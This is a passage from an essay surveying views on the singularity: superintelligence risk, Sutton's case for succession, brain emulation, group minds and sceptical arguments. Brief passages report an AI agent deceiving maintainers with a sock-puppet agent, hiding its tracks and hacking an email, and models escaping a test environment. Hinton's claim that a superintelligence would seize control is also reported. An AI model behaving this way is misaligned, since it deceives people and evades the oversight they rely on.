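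Bostrom's argument has two gaps. His figure for the retina covers only input, whereas Musk's complaint is mainly about output. The argument also overlooks the many possible devices, such as an artificial memory, that are more than a bare electrode but less than a prosthesis for the entire brain. These could help a person before anyone knew how to build the rest. Useful implants are therefore more likely than Bostrom suggests. But the gaps give less support to the idea that implants will produce the *first* superintelligence, because a person with perfect recall and a fast connection would still do most of their thinking at the speed of neurons.

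He takes one biological route, genetic selection, more seriously. According to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's notes on the book, he thinks it might produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. But children take about two decades to grow up, while engineers can release a new version of a program in months.

### Exclusion as a danger

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, fear a superintelligence with no human part. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Bostrom's book warns that this danger might exceed every earlier threat from technology, including nuclear weapons.

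Such a machine could endanger people without being hostile to them. Chalmers gives the example of a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He says people could not expect to survive it in the long run. Hutter describes how that might happen. If the growing machine society turns more and more matter into computers, as well as making its existing ones more efficient, people outside it will have to compete with it for resources and will probably lose. If it only makes its existing computers more efficient, people outside it will see an incomprehensible transformation of matter but may otherwise come to no harm.

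Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's example of an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in. Greater intelligence therefore removes the danger of a machine taking its orders too literally. But Hinton thinks control is useful for almost any task, so even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take it away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done".

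Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described a small example at a lecture with Hinton in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave a challenge to an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude, and the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete it. When the project's maintainers got in its way, the agent covered its tracks and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also hacked a maintainer's email. The episode shows that a system can treat people as obstacles without anybody giving it a hostile goal. It can't show what a superintelligence would do, because the agent was far from superintelligent.

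One proposed remedy is to make the machine care about people. Yudkowsky has advocated AI that its designers can prove will always have benign values and build only successors that share them. Chalmers calls this an ideal to aim for, but thinks it optimistic to expect such a constrained project to finish first. Hinton also wants developers to build in a lasting concern for people, but EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he doubts it would survive in systems that can change their own code.

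A more hopeful possibility goes back to Immanuel Kant. If a fully rational being is also moral, and intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also be a morality explosion. David Hume held instead that a fully rational being can want anything at all. Chalmers leans towards Hume without being certain, and Hinton plainly agrees with Hume, since he calls being intelligent and wanting what people want "two very different things". Good is said to have offered a third reason for kindness, a rule that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. Vinge found the rule wonderful but had trouble explaining what the superior would gain by following it.

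### Machines as heirs

Moravec accepted that machines would displace people and was not sorry. In *Mind Children* he argued that human beings are already products of culture as much as of genes. Intelligent machines would carry the culture on without the biology. People would benefit from their work for a time, but the machines would eventually go their own way, as children do, while their elderly parents faded away. He thought that little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. (He also described how individuals might go along, by moving their minds into machines.)

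Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, makes the best-known recent case. He set it out in four steps in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster:

1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

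Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable and gives reasons to welcome it. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds will be understood by their makers, so they can change in ways and at speeds that replicators can't. He counts the arrival of designed minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urges people to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

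His conclusion is broader than the view that superintelligence will have no human part, because he expects succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans". According to the four steps, the most intelligent things will win, but the steps don't specify what those things are made of. He also doesn't think succession would make people pointless. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, a host asked whether humans would become irrelevant, and he answered that he didn't think that was true at all.

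Hinton could accept all four of Sutton's steps. He also thinks that power follows intelligence, and says that nature has few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. They disagree about whether people should mind. Sutton says people can choose to regard the machines as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel objected that kinship is little reason to welcome a successor, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand the future to them. He wanted people to give AI good values, as parents try to raise honest children without planning their careers.

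Sutton replied that most people have never controlled nuclear weapons or even their own governments, so they have less to lose than they think. He thinks the world is in a pretty bad state, and that people shouldn't feel entitled to the future because they were here first. He also fears that anyone who insists on one global future will end up fighting those who want another. His reply has some force as an objection to centralised control, but it is weaker as an answer to Patel, because having little say over the future is no reason not to care whether you have one.

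Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, but this is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument. If nobody can decide for humanity, nobody can consent for it either, and an inevitable succession will happen even to people who refuse it.

Some people who are open to succession are more selective about the successor. Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Sutton for a podcast episode called *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor". In January 2026, he and the writer Robert Wright discussed whether it matters if the AI is sentient, and Wright (2026) also lists a segment on successions to avoid. The question about sentience is serious for Moravec and Sutton because, if the successors feel nothing, there may be nobody to inherit what humans leave behind.

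Temperament seems to explain some of the disagreement, and both sides admit it. Sutton told Patel that a lot depends on how you feel about change. Fisher and Severini cite Hinton's remark that optimists and pessimists about technology differ mainly in mood, and that he is "mildly depressed".

### Who will "we" be by then?

Kurzweil replies to both Hinton and Moravec that "we" will already be partly machine by the time there is a superintelligence, so it can neither exclude us nor inherit from us. A month before Kurzweil's remark about Mars, Hinton had said almost the reverse, in the words that became the headline of Constantin (2026), *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Kurzweil has a point because AI has absorbed a great deal of human culture, but so does Hinton, because a machine can know everything about what people want without sharing those wants.

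Kurzweil's reply depends on which technology arrives first, and his timetable puts human-level AI before the merger. How much that order matters depends on how quickly superintelligence follows. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge distinguished soft takeoffs, which last for years, from hard ones, which are over very quickly, and he listed books by Kurzweil and Moravec under soft takeoffs. In a soft takeoff, people might have time to connect while they still had something to contribute, but in a hard one even a year's delay between human-level AI and a working interface would be far too long.

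Chalmers would prefer enhanced or emulated humans to come first, because they would probably share human values, whose faults people at least understand. But he thinks other AI research may well produce superintelligence sooner, and that trying to deter it is probably unrealistic. The first superintelligence would then have no human part. People could merge with it later only with its permission, for example if it valued human enhancement and helped them catch up.

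## The views that people join as brain copies or as members of a group mind

People could also become part of a superintelligence without connecting their brains to it. A computer could run a copy of a person's brain, or a network could link so many people and machines that together they outthink any single member. Both routes avoid the bottleneck Bostrom saw in implants, because a copy doesn't need the biological brain and a member of a network can use a keyboard. Copying might include about a thousand people, while a network might include everyone who is online, though perhaps not for long.

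### Scan, model and run

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap for copying a brain after a workshop in Oxford. It has three steps:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and image them finely enough to show the connections between neurons.
2. **Model.** Software traces each neuron through the images, identifies its type and estimates how it affects its neighbours.
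3. **Run.** A computer updates the state of every neuron from moment to moment, and simulates a body and surroundings for the copy.

To copy a brain, engineers would need an inventory of its parts and the rules by which each part responds to the others. They wouldn't need to know how the brain thinks, just as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that engineers would need some understanding to decide which data matter and to test the result.

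Brain emulation depends on scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour can be modelled without its small-scale detail. A program can emulate an old computer without modelling the electric currents in its chips, because the currents affect the results only through the ones and zeros they represent. In turbulent water, however, small eddies change large ones, so a model that leaves out the small eddies gets the large ones wrong. If brains resemble computers in this respect, simple rules will do below some level of detail, but if they resemble turbulence, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, most workshop participants guessed that the right level lay somewhere between firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them, but the question is still open.

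The roadmap also ranks degrees of success. A "species generic" emulation would behave and learn as humans do. An "individual" emulation would also keep most of the memories and skills of one particular person. Only an individual emulation copies anybody, since a generic one would be a humanlike mind with no human past. (Whether even an individual emulation *is* the person is a separate question.)

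### An economy of copies

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson works out what would happen if copying brains became cheap, which he thinks might take a century. He calls the copies "ems". An employer could train one em for a job and then copy it a million times.

Copying brain emulations, or "ems", would sharply lower wages. As long as an em earns more than its computer costs to run, somebody can profit by making another, and according to Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), the number of ems can grow as fast as factories can make hardware. Wages therefore fall until they barely cover an em's running costs. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, reports that most ems would live at this subsistence level, paying for energy and renting the hardware they run on. Biological people, who need more than electricity to live, would lose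 most jobs to ems.

Ems could also run at different speeds. Hanson told Gizmodo, in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, that hardware for running an em twice as fast would cost twice as much. If someone scanned a forty-year-old woman without harming her, her copy could run a thousand times faster than a human brain, roughly the speed Hanson considers typical.

| Time for the woman | Time for her copy |
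|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| An 8-hour working day | 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work |
| One month | 83 years |

If she takes ten seconds to ask her copy a question, the copy waits what feels like most of an afternoon for her to finish. A month after the scan, she is still forty, but the copy has lived another 83 years, so two-thirds of its life consists of experiences she never had.

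Even the copy may not be superintelligent. It has had far more time to think, but it is only a faster version of the same mind, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. He also doubted that a mind of fixed capacity could go on indefinitely. Within several millennia, he thought, it would just be repeating itself, like a looped tape. A copy running a thousand times faster would reach that point within a few calendar years, unless somebody enhanced it or restarted it from a backup.

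Hanson expects the em economy to double at least once a month, compared with about every fifteen years for today's economy. To unenhanced people this would certainly look like a singularity. But an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience a month as 83 years, so the economy would seem to it to grow more slowly than today's economy seems to us. Ems might therefore be able to follow changes that are too fast for unenhanced people.

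Very few people would be included. Reason describes competing clans of billions or even trillions of ems, all copied from about a thousand people, or roughly one person in eight million. An employer who can copy the best worker for a job has little reason to scan the second best. Everyone else would need assets to live on. Those without any might have to rely on charity, and Hanson suggests that charity from ems may mainly mean offering people the chance to become ems. He presents this as the likely outcome if nobody intervenes, not as what he wants.

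Competition from ordinary AI is a serious problem for this scenario. An em that earns only enough to subsist can't pay its rent if a program with no human original can do the same job on half the hardware. Hanson's economy therefore works only if emulation arrives before AI that can do most jobs, or is at least cheaper than that AI. Sandberg and Bostrom had already listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

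### From a fly to a person

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews what researchers had achieved since the roadmap. It distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the workings of a brain, from a simulation, which only has to match its outputs. A language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation, so people can't copy themselves into a computer by writing a great deal. If asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, the model would most likely make up a memory, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

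The largest complete wiring diagram so far covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All of it | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
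| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; checking unfinished | Particular circuits and reflexes |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All of it | Whole brain, with several behaviours |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Single regions, such as 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | Test runs near human scale, with much simplified neurons |

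The mapped piece of mouse cortex has about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. The mapped human piece is 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The demonstration was impressive because the wiring came from a real fly and the model produced several behaviours. But Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* mentions that machine learning had to predict which chemical signals the neurons use, and Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model can't form memories. The lack of memory matters to anyone hoping to survive as a copy, and it leaves the model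 short of even a generic emulation as the roadmap defines one, since that has to learn as its species does.

Mapping a human brain would also produce an enormous amount of data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) and those of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. The best compression they report, by a factor of 128, would reduce the human images to 16 to 22 exabytes. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, mostly because of faster microscopes and AI that traces the neurons. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish.

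A complete map would not be enough, because wiring alone doesn't determine how each neuron behaves. Researchers learn that by recording living brains, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or roughly 1%. Physical limits may prevent complete recordings of a mammal's brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to use small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. A map of one brain also can't replace a map of another, because up to half of the connections can differ even between worms of the same age and sex.

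The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, estimates that full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish are three to eight years away and that a human emulation is a few decades away. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which looks very optimistic because the largest dense map covers about 0.2% of a mouse's brain. Stanford researchers are instead trying to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, trained on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about its feasibility and usefulness. Even if it works, a model trained to match recordings could turn out to be a simulation rather than an emulation.

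If the Allen Institute's estimate is about right, the first superintelligence is unlikely to be a copied person unless AI stalls for decades. AI has already sped up brain mapping and could speed it up further. In that case, copies of people would come after very capable machines and with their help, as in Kurzweil's timetable for the merger of humans and AI.

### How a group could outthink its members

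A group mind wouldn't need a brain scanner. In 1993, Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was well under way and that most of the people developing it hadn't noticed. He guessed that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He wanted software designers to treat a team as a "combination organism" and to invent rules of order that would keep members' egos from getting in the way of their expertise. He considered the internet the fastest-moving project of this kind. In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he asked what would happen if "the internet itself" became intelligent, but no longer mentioned the users who might wake up with it.

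Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excluded organisations, but his 2014 book allows them to qualify as collective superintelligences. He defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many lesser intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of anything that exists today. No present organisation meets this definition, but a much larger or better coordinated one might. The book also describes speed and quality superintelligence, which roughly match Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. A clan of Hanson's ems could be both a speed and a collective superintelligence.

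*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives two main reasons why human groups can outperform individuals. Members can work in parallel, so the group can do more in a day, and keep track of more, than one person can. They can also specialise, so together they know things that no single member would have time to learn. Efficient specialists then free other people to specialise, as farmers did for Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

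Communication limits both advantages. Ten people form 45 pairs, but a thousand people form almost 500,000, far too many for everyone to consult everyone else. Large organisations therefore rely on layers of managers who pass on summaries. A network that carried more information between members could make the group cleverer without making any member cleverer. For the same reason, groups of AI agents should have an advantage over groups of people, because they can exchange information much faster. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that talks to every employee.

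They also set a much higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom's original comparison with the best individual brains. A system has to outperform a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

### What the slow members would do

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, expects a "Global Brain", a nervous system for the planet in which billions of people and AI systems continuously exchange data and suggestions. He doubts that an AI could become superintelligent alone by rewriting its own code. Rewriting might make the AI more efficient, but it wouldn't add to what the AI knows about the world. New knowledge requires observation and experiment, which he thinks people do best together, supported by AI, robots and instruments.

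He sees AI as a partner without ambitions. Living things have a drive to survive because they must constantly maintain themselves, he argues, whereas language models have no such drive and get their goals from their users. He also thinks they are very unlikely to produce a plan that most people would find monstrous, because they have learned human values from human writing. The agent that hacked a maintainer's email weakens this argument, since it needed no ambitions to deceive people. His point about observation is stronger, but it shows only that somebody has to collect data, and an AI that could run its own laboratories might not need people to do it.

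In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a broader case for the group view. They call the idea of a single godlike mind "almost certainly wrong", because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of being social, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. They expect the next leap to involve eight billion people and hundreds of billions, eventually trillions, of AI agents. One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. This combined system would grow like a city, with institutions in which people and AI systems check one another.

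Two of their examples also support the opposite conclusion. They write that a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts belonged to a system more intelligent than he was, but belonging to it evidently did not make him superintelligent. They also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, produce something like a debate among several perspectives, and that these debates account for the models' advantage on hard problems. This is good evidence that reasoning benefits from argument, but a single machine produced all the perspectives, with no human participants.

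Other proposals give people a specific role. *Intelligent System of Emergent Knowledge* (2025) describes a network in which seven billion people and AI agents collaborate as peers, with people providing creativity, ethics and values. In *LLM-Assisted Iterative Evolution with Swarm Intelligence Toward SuperBrain* (2025), millions of users shape how AI models develop by interacting with them.

Such jobs may not last, because people would slow the group down. If an AI agent works a thousand times faster than a person and does 99% of a task that would take one person 1,000 hours, the agent needs about one hour, and a person needs ten to do the rest. The person's 1% of the work then takes about 91% of the total time. If the agent could do that last 1% equally well, leaving the person out would make the group about eleven times faster, which would give competing groups a strong reason to do so.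 People would keep their place only where they add something the agents can't, and finding out how often they do will require experiments on human-AI teams.

Genewein and colleagues consider defining a system as superintelligent once it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition and decide against it, partly because they think it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add nothing to the thinking, they would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

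People who chose a superintelligence's goals would still be useful, but that wouldn't make them part of it. Everyone online could belong to a global brain as long as their observations and ideas improved its thinking. Once they only chose its goals, they would be members in name only, much like the owners of Good's docile machine.

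## The view that no singularity is coming

Sceptics expect none of these futures, or at least none of them soon. Some doubt that engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a person, some expect such machines but no runaway self-improvement, and some think that even brilliant machines would change the world slowly. Progress in AI has greatly weakened the first doubt, but the other two much less.

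Part of the dispute is now about whether the singularity has already begun. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney disagreed in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). According to the version their university published, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), AI can't yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter.

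### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that Kurzweil's date of 2045 was much too early. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that fast computers are useless without the right software, which people could get by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They didn't expect any of these to succeed by 2045, though they granted that a singularity might happen one day.

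They thought a "complexity brake" would slow progress in understanding the brain. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that a natural system gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it, because each part turns out to need its own specialised theory. Evolution has refined each circuit of the brain separately, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors. Kling thinks the same brake slows research on cancer and macroeconomics.

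A calculation by the neuroscientist Christof Koch makes the brake look severe. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports that, even with help from Moore's law, working through the possible interactions of 2 million neurons in the visual cortex would take about 10 million years. Engineers group the components of a circuit into modules, and Koch suggested that if the brain is also modular, researchers would have far fewer interactions to work through.

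Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, which he had written to answer such criticisms. He repeated his argument that the brain's initial design has to fit into the genome. He also denied that software had stagnated, citing a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

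The argument from the genome is incomplete, because the genome limits what a brain starts with but not what it learns. But AI has developed in much the same way. Engineers write a fairly short learning program, and training then sets billions of numbers that nobody designed. The resulting systems do original mathematics and professional programming, although neuroscientists are still a long way from understanding the brain. Allen and Greaves were probably right that the brain gets harder to understand as research advances, but their argument has fared at least as badly as any other sceptical argument because AI advanced without that understanding.

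Allen and Greaves's argument has held up better for copying brains. Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that people can scan and simulate a system they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this objection with an example that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also uses. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the diagram doesn't show how the parts work together. Researchers trying to emulate brains still have this problem with their maps of the brain's wiring. Kurzweil's merger needs some of the same knowledge, so the complexity brake may delay joining brains to machines long after it has stopped slowing progress in machine intelligence.

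The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes a related objection. She argues that nobody knows how to build something smarter than people, so nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would do it, and forecasts that this will happen by 2030 are therefore baseless. Olle Häggström replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that by this standard nobody could ever forecast an invention, because anyone who could describe one in full would already have invented it. Hattiangadi also overlooks that AI builders often can't specify the operations of the systems they already have.

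### Is human intelligence a threshold?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubts only that a machine's intelligence would grow exponentially once it began redesigning itself.

Walsh begins with two quibbles about mathematics. The function 1/(1 − *t*) reaches infinity at *t* = 1, but 2ᵗ never reaches it at any finite *t*, so exponential growth contains no singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil had already answered this in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), explaining that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, not a point of infinity. Walsh's other quibble is harder to answer. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so whether intelligence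 "explodes" depends on how people measure it, and they have not agreed on a unit.

Walsh then objects to treating the human level as a tipping point. Human intelligence is a range, and it is unclear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. He adds that Copernicus and Darwin should have taught people to be wary of thinking themselves special.

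Believers in a runaway reply that the human level matters because only people design intelligent machines, so a machine that matched them could take over the work. Walsh says this assumes what it has to prove, because people may not be intelligent enough to build a machine that can start a runaway. His objection is effective against Good, who thought an explosion would follow "unquestionably", but weaker against the more modest claim that machines can take over AI research one skill at a time. AI has advanced unevenly, overtaking people at some kinds of work long before others. Walsh was right to doubt that there would be one decisive moment, but research could speed up without one.

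One of the arguments Walsh considers strongest is that doing a task well is different from getting better at improving oneself. A program that learns to recognise speech doesn't also learn to design better learning programs. In 2016 he pointed out that people had made all the improvements to deep learning, the method behind most AI of recent years.

This argument is much less convincing now, because learning programs are software and AI now writes software, including software for AI research. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the narrower claim that no system has shown sustained, open-ended and *autonomous* self-improvement. That can stay true as long as people direct the research, even if AI does most of it. AI's contribution can be measured, and forecasters who find it large now make bolder predictions. The AI Futures Project now estimates that an intelligence explosion will start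 in 2027, according to *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026).

### Harder ideas and more researchers

Self-improvement could also slow down. Walsh points out that progress in AI has often been quick at first and then very difficult, so each gain could be smaller than the last. Chalmers acknowledged this possibility.

The writer Ramez Naam gives an example in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, since the square root of 2 is about 1.4. The successor would manage only 19%, and the whole series would end at twice the intelligence of the first AI. The ceiling, however, comes from giving every AI the same amount of time and making it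 start from nothing. If each one built on its predecessor's work and never stopped, intelligence would grow in a straight line. There would be no explosion, but no ceiling either. (Naam hasn't changed his mind. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, links to a guest post from September 2026 in which Naam argues that an explosion is not imminent.)

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of the hypothesis rely on assumptions about growth that they haven't adequately supported. They expect machines to become many times more intelligent than any human within years or months. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper stresses that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

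Thorstad doubts that a singularity is coming, mainly because good ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work. Keeping Moore's law going, for instance, came to require about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

He also doubts that better hardware brings proportionate intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains. Walsh's quibble about scales counts against the sceptics here. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving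 exponentially by another reasonable measure, its odds against that opponent.

Ideas getting harder to find would not necessarily slow progress either. If AI does the research, every improvement in AI also adds to the research effort. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the rate at which it does research, but each doubling requires one and a half times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all the later ones together would in theory take three more, although physical limits would intervene. But if each doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

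The dispute with Thorstad is therefore about which grows faster, the difficulty of research or the capacity to do it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, calls the evidence mixed but finds some support for the idea that returns to research are high enough for software improvements alone to produce runaway progress. It also cites the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed twelve arguments and gave even odds that AI will make the economy grow about ten times faster by the end of the century. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that rapid self-improvement could still quickly bring changes that matter for safety.

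Thorstad is right that believers have the burden of proof, and AI's recent successes haven't met it. However, most of his evidence comes from a time when all researchers were human and nobody could copy them. A few quick rounds of improvement wouldn't settle the question either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that a bigger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the time needed for the next, and that checking each new system may take more and more resources.

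Walsh adds that intelligence may have a limit. Physics restricts any machine, and complex systems can have limits that nobody would guess from their parts, such as the 100 to 250 stable relationships that a person can maintain. There are also mathematical problems that no computer can solve, however fast it is. All this is true, but people are subject to the same mathematics, and a machine only has to be far more intelligent than people to be superintelligent. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit.

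If Walsh is right that machines will overtake people without runaway growth in intelligence, the takeoff would be soft, which would leave more time for people to merge with machines.

### Waiting for experiments

An AI may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, however clever it is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this with an agent that chooses which hypothesis to test. With probability *β* it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks one at random, with a chance *r* that it is productive. Its overall chance of a productive test is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

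When good hypotheses are rare, *r* is close to zero and the chance is close to *β*. An agent that always chooses correctly then makes progress at most ten times as fast as one with a *β* of 0.1, because intelligence helps an agent choose tests but doesn't shorten them. In the simulations, even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, but only 9.4 when each took one.

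The factor of ten follows from the value chosen for the weaker agent. If human researchers pick the best hypothesis only once in a thousand attempts, the ceiling is a thousand. A more intelligent agent might also design quicker tests or run many at once, which the model doesn't allow. The contrast between digital and physical work is more convincing, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work largely avoids the delay. Much AI research is digital, while the nanobots in Kurzweil's scenario would need years of tests in living bodies. The bottleneck may therefore delay the merger of humans with AI far more than the development of AI itself.

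### Slow spread

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against a singularity without assuming that AI research will slow down. They separate inventing new methods from developing useful products, and both from the much slower process of people and institutions changing how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and they took decades to redesign buildings and jobs around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread on a similar timescale, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are cautious.

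They also reject the comparison between AI and an unaided human brain. People have always extended their abilities with tools, and AI is another tool, so the people who use it will become more capable too. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI, so people would stay in control of very capable machines without becoming part of them.

The evidence from electricity is good, but AI can help people adopt it in ways that electricity couldn't. AI agents can rewrite a company's software, and a new firm staffed mostly by agents would have few habits to unlearn. AI developers can also use their own systems immediately, so an intelligence explosion could start inside a few companies while hospitals and courts were still negotiating their first AI contracts. And AI can affect people who never adopted it. As Riemer and Peter recount, OpenAI disclosed in July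 2026 that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Still, better test results can't refute a claim about the spread of technology. Daily life has changed much less than computing, as Freddie deBoer complains in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds no obvious acceleration in American economic growth between 2002 and 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

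### What happens when computing gets cheap

The Australian economist John Quiggin noticed the same contrast when he waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited. In his *Singularity draft review* (2005), he took only Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's law seriously, and asked how the falling cost of computing would affect the rest of the economy.

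Suppose the price of computing halves. If people respond by buying three times as much, they spend 50% more on it. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less. The elasticity of demand is above one when a price cut raises spending and below one when it lowers spending.

If the elasticity is above one, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, which then grows roughly as fast as computing does. This had already happened in communications, where technical progress jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5% a year to 70% for anything that could go digital. If the elasticity is below one, computing becomes almost free and gradually stops adding to growth, while everything else continues as before. Steady growth of about 3% a year requires an elasticity very close to one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge.

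He suggested that the economy might stay on it because, in problems such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes exponentially more computing. He called such problems "polynomial", and promised to fix the error after a commenter pointed it out. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but unlike most of Kurzweil's critics, he refused to rule out a great acceleration in growth.

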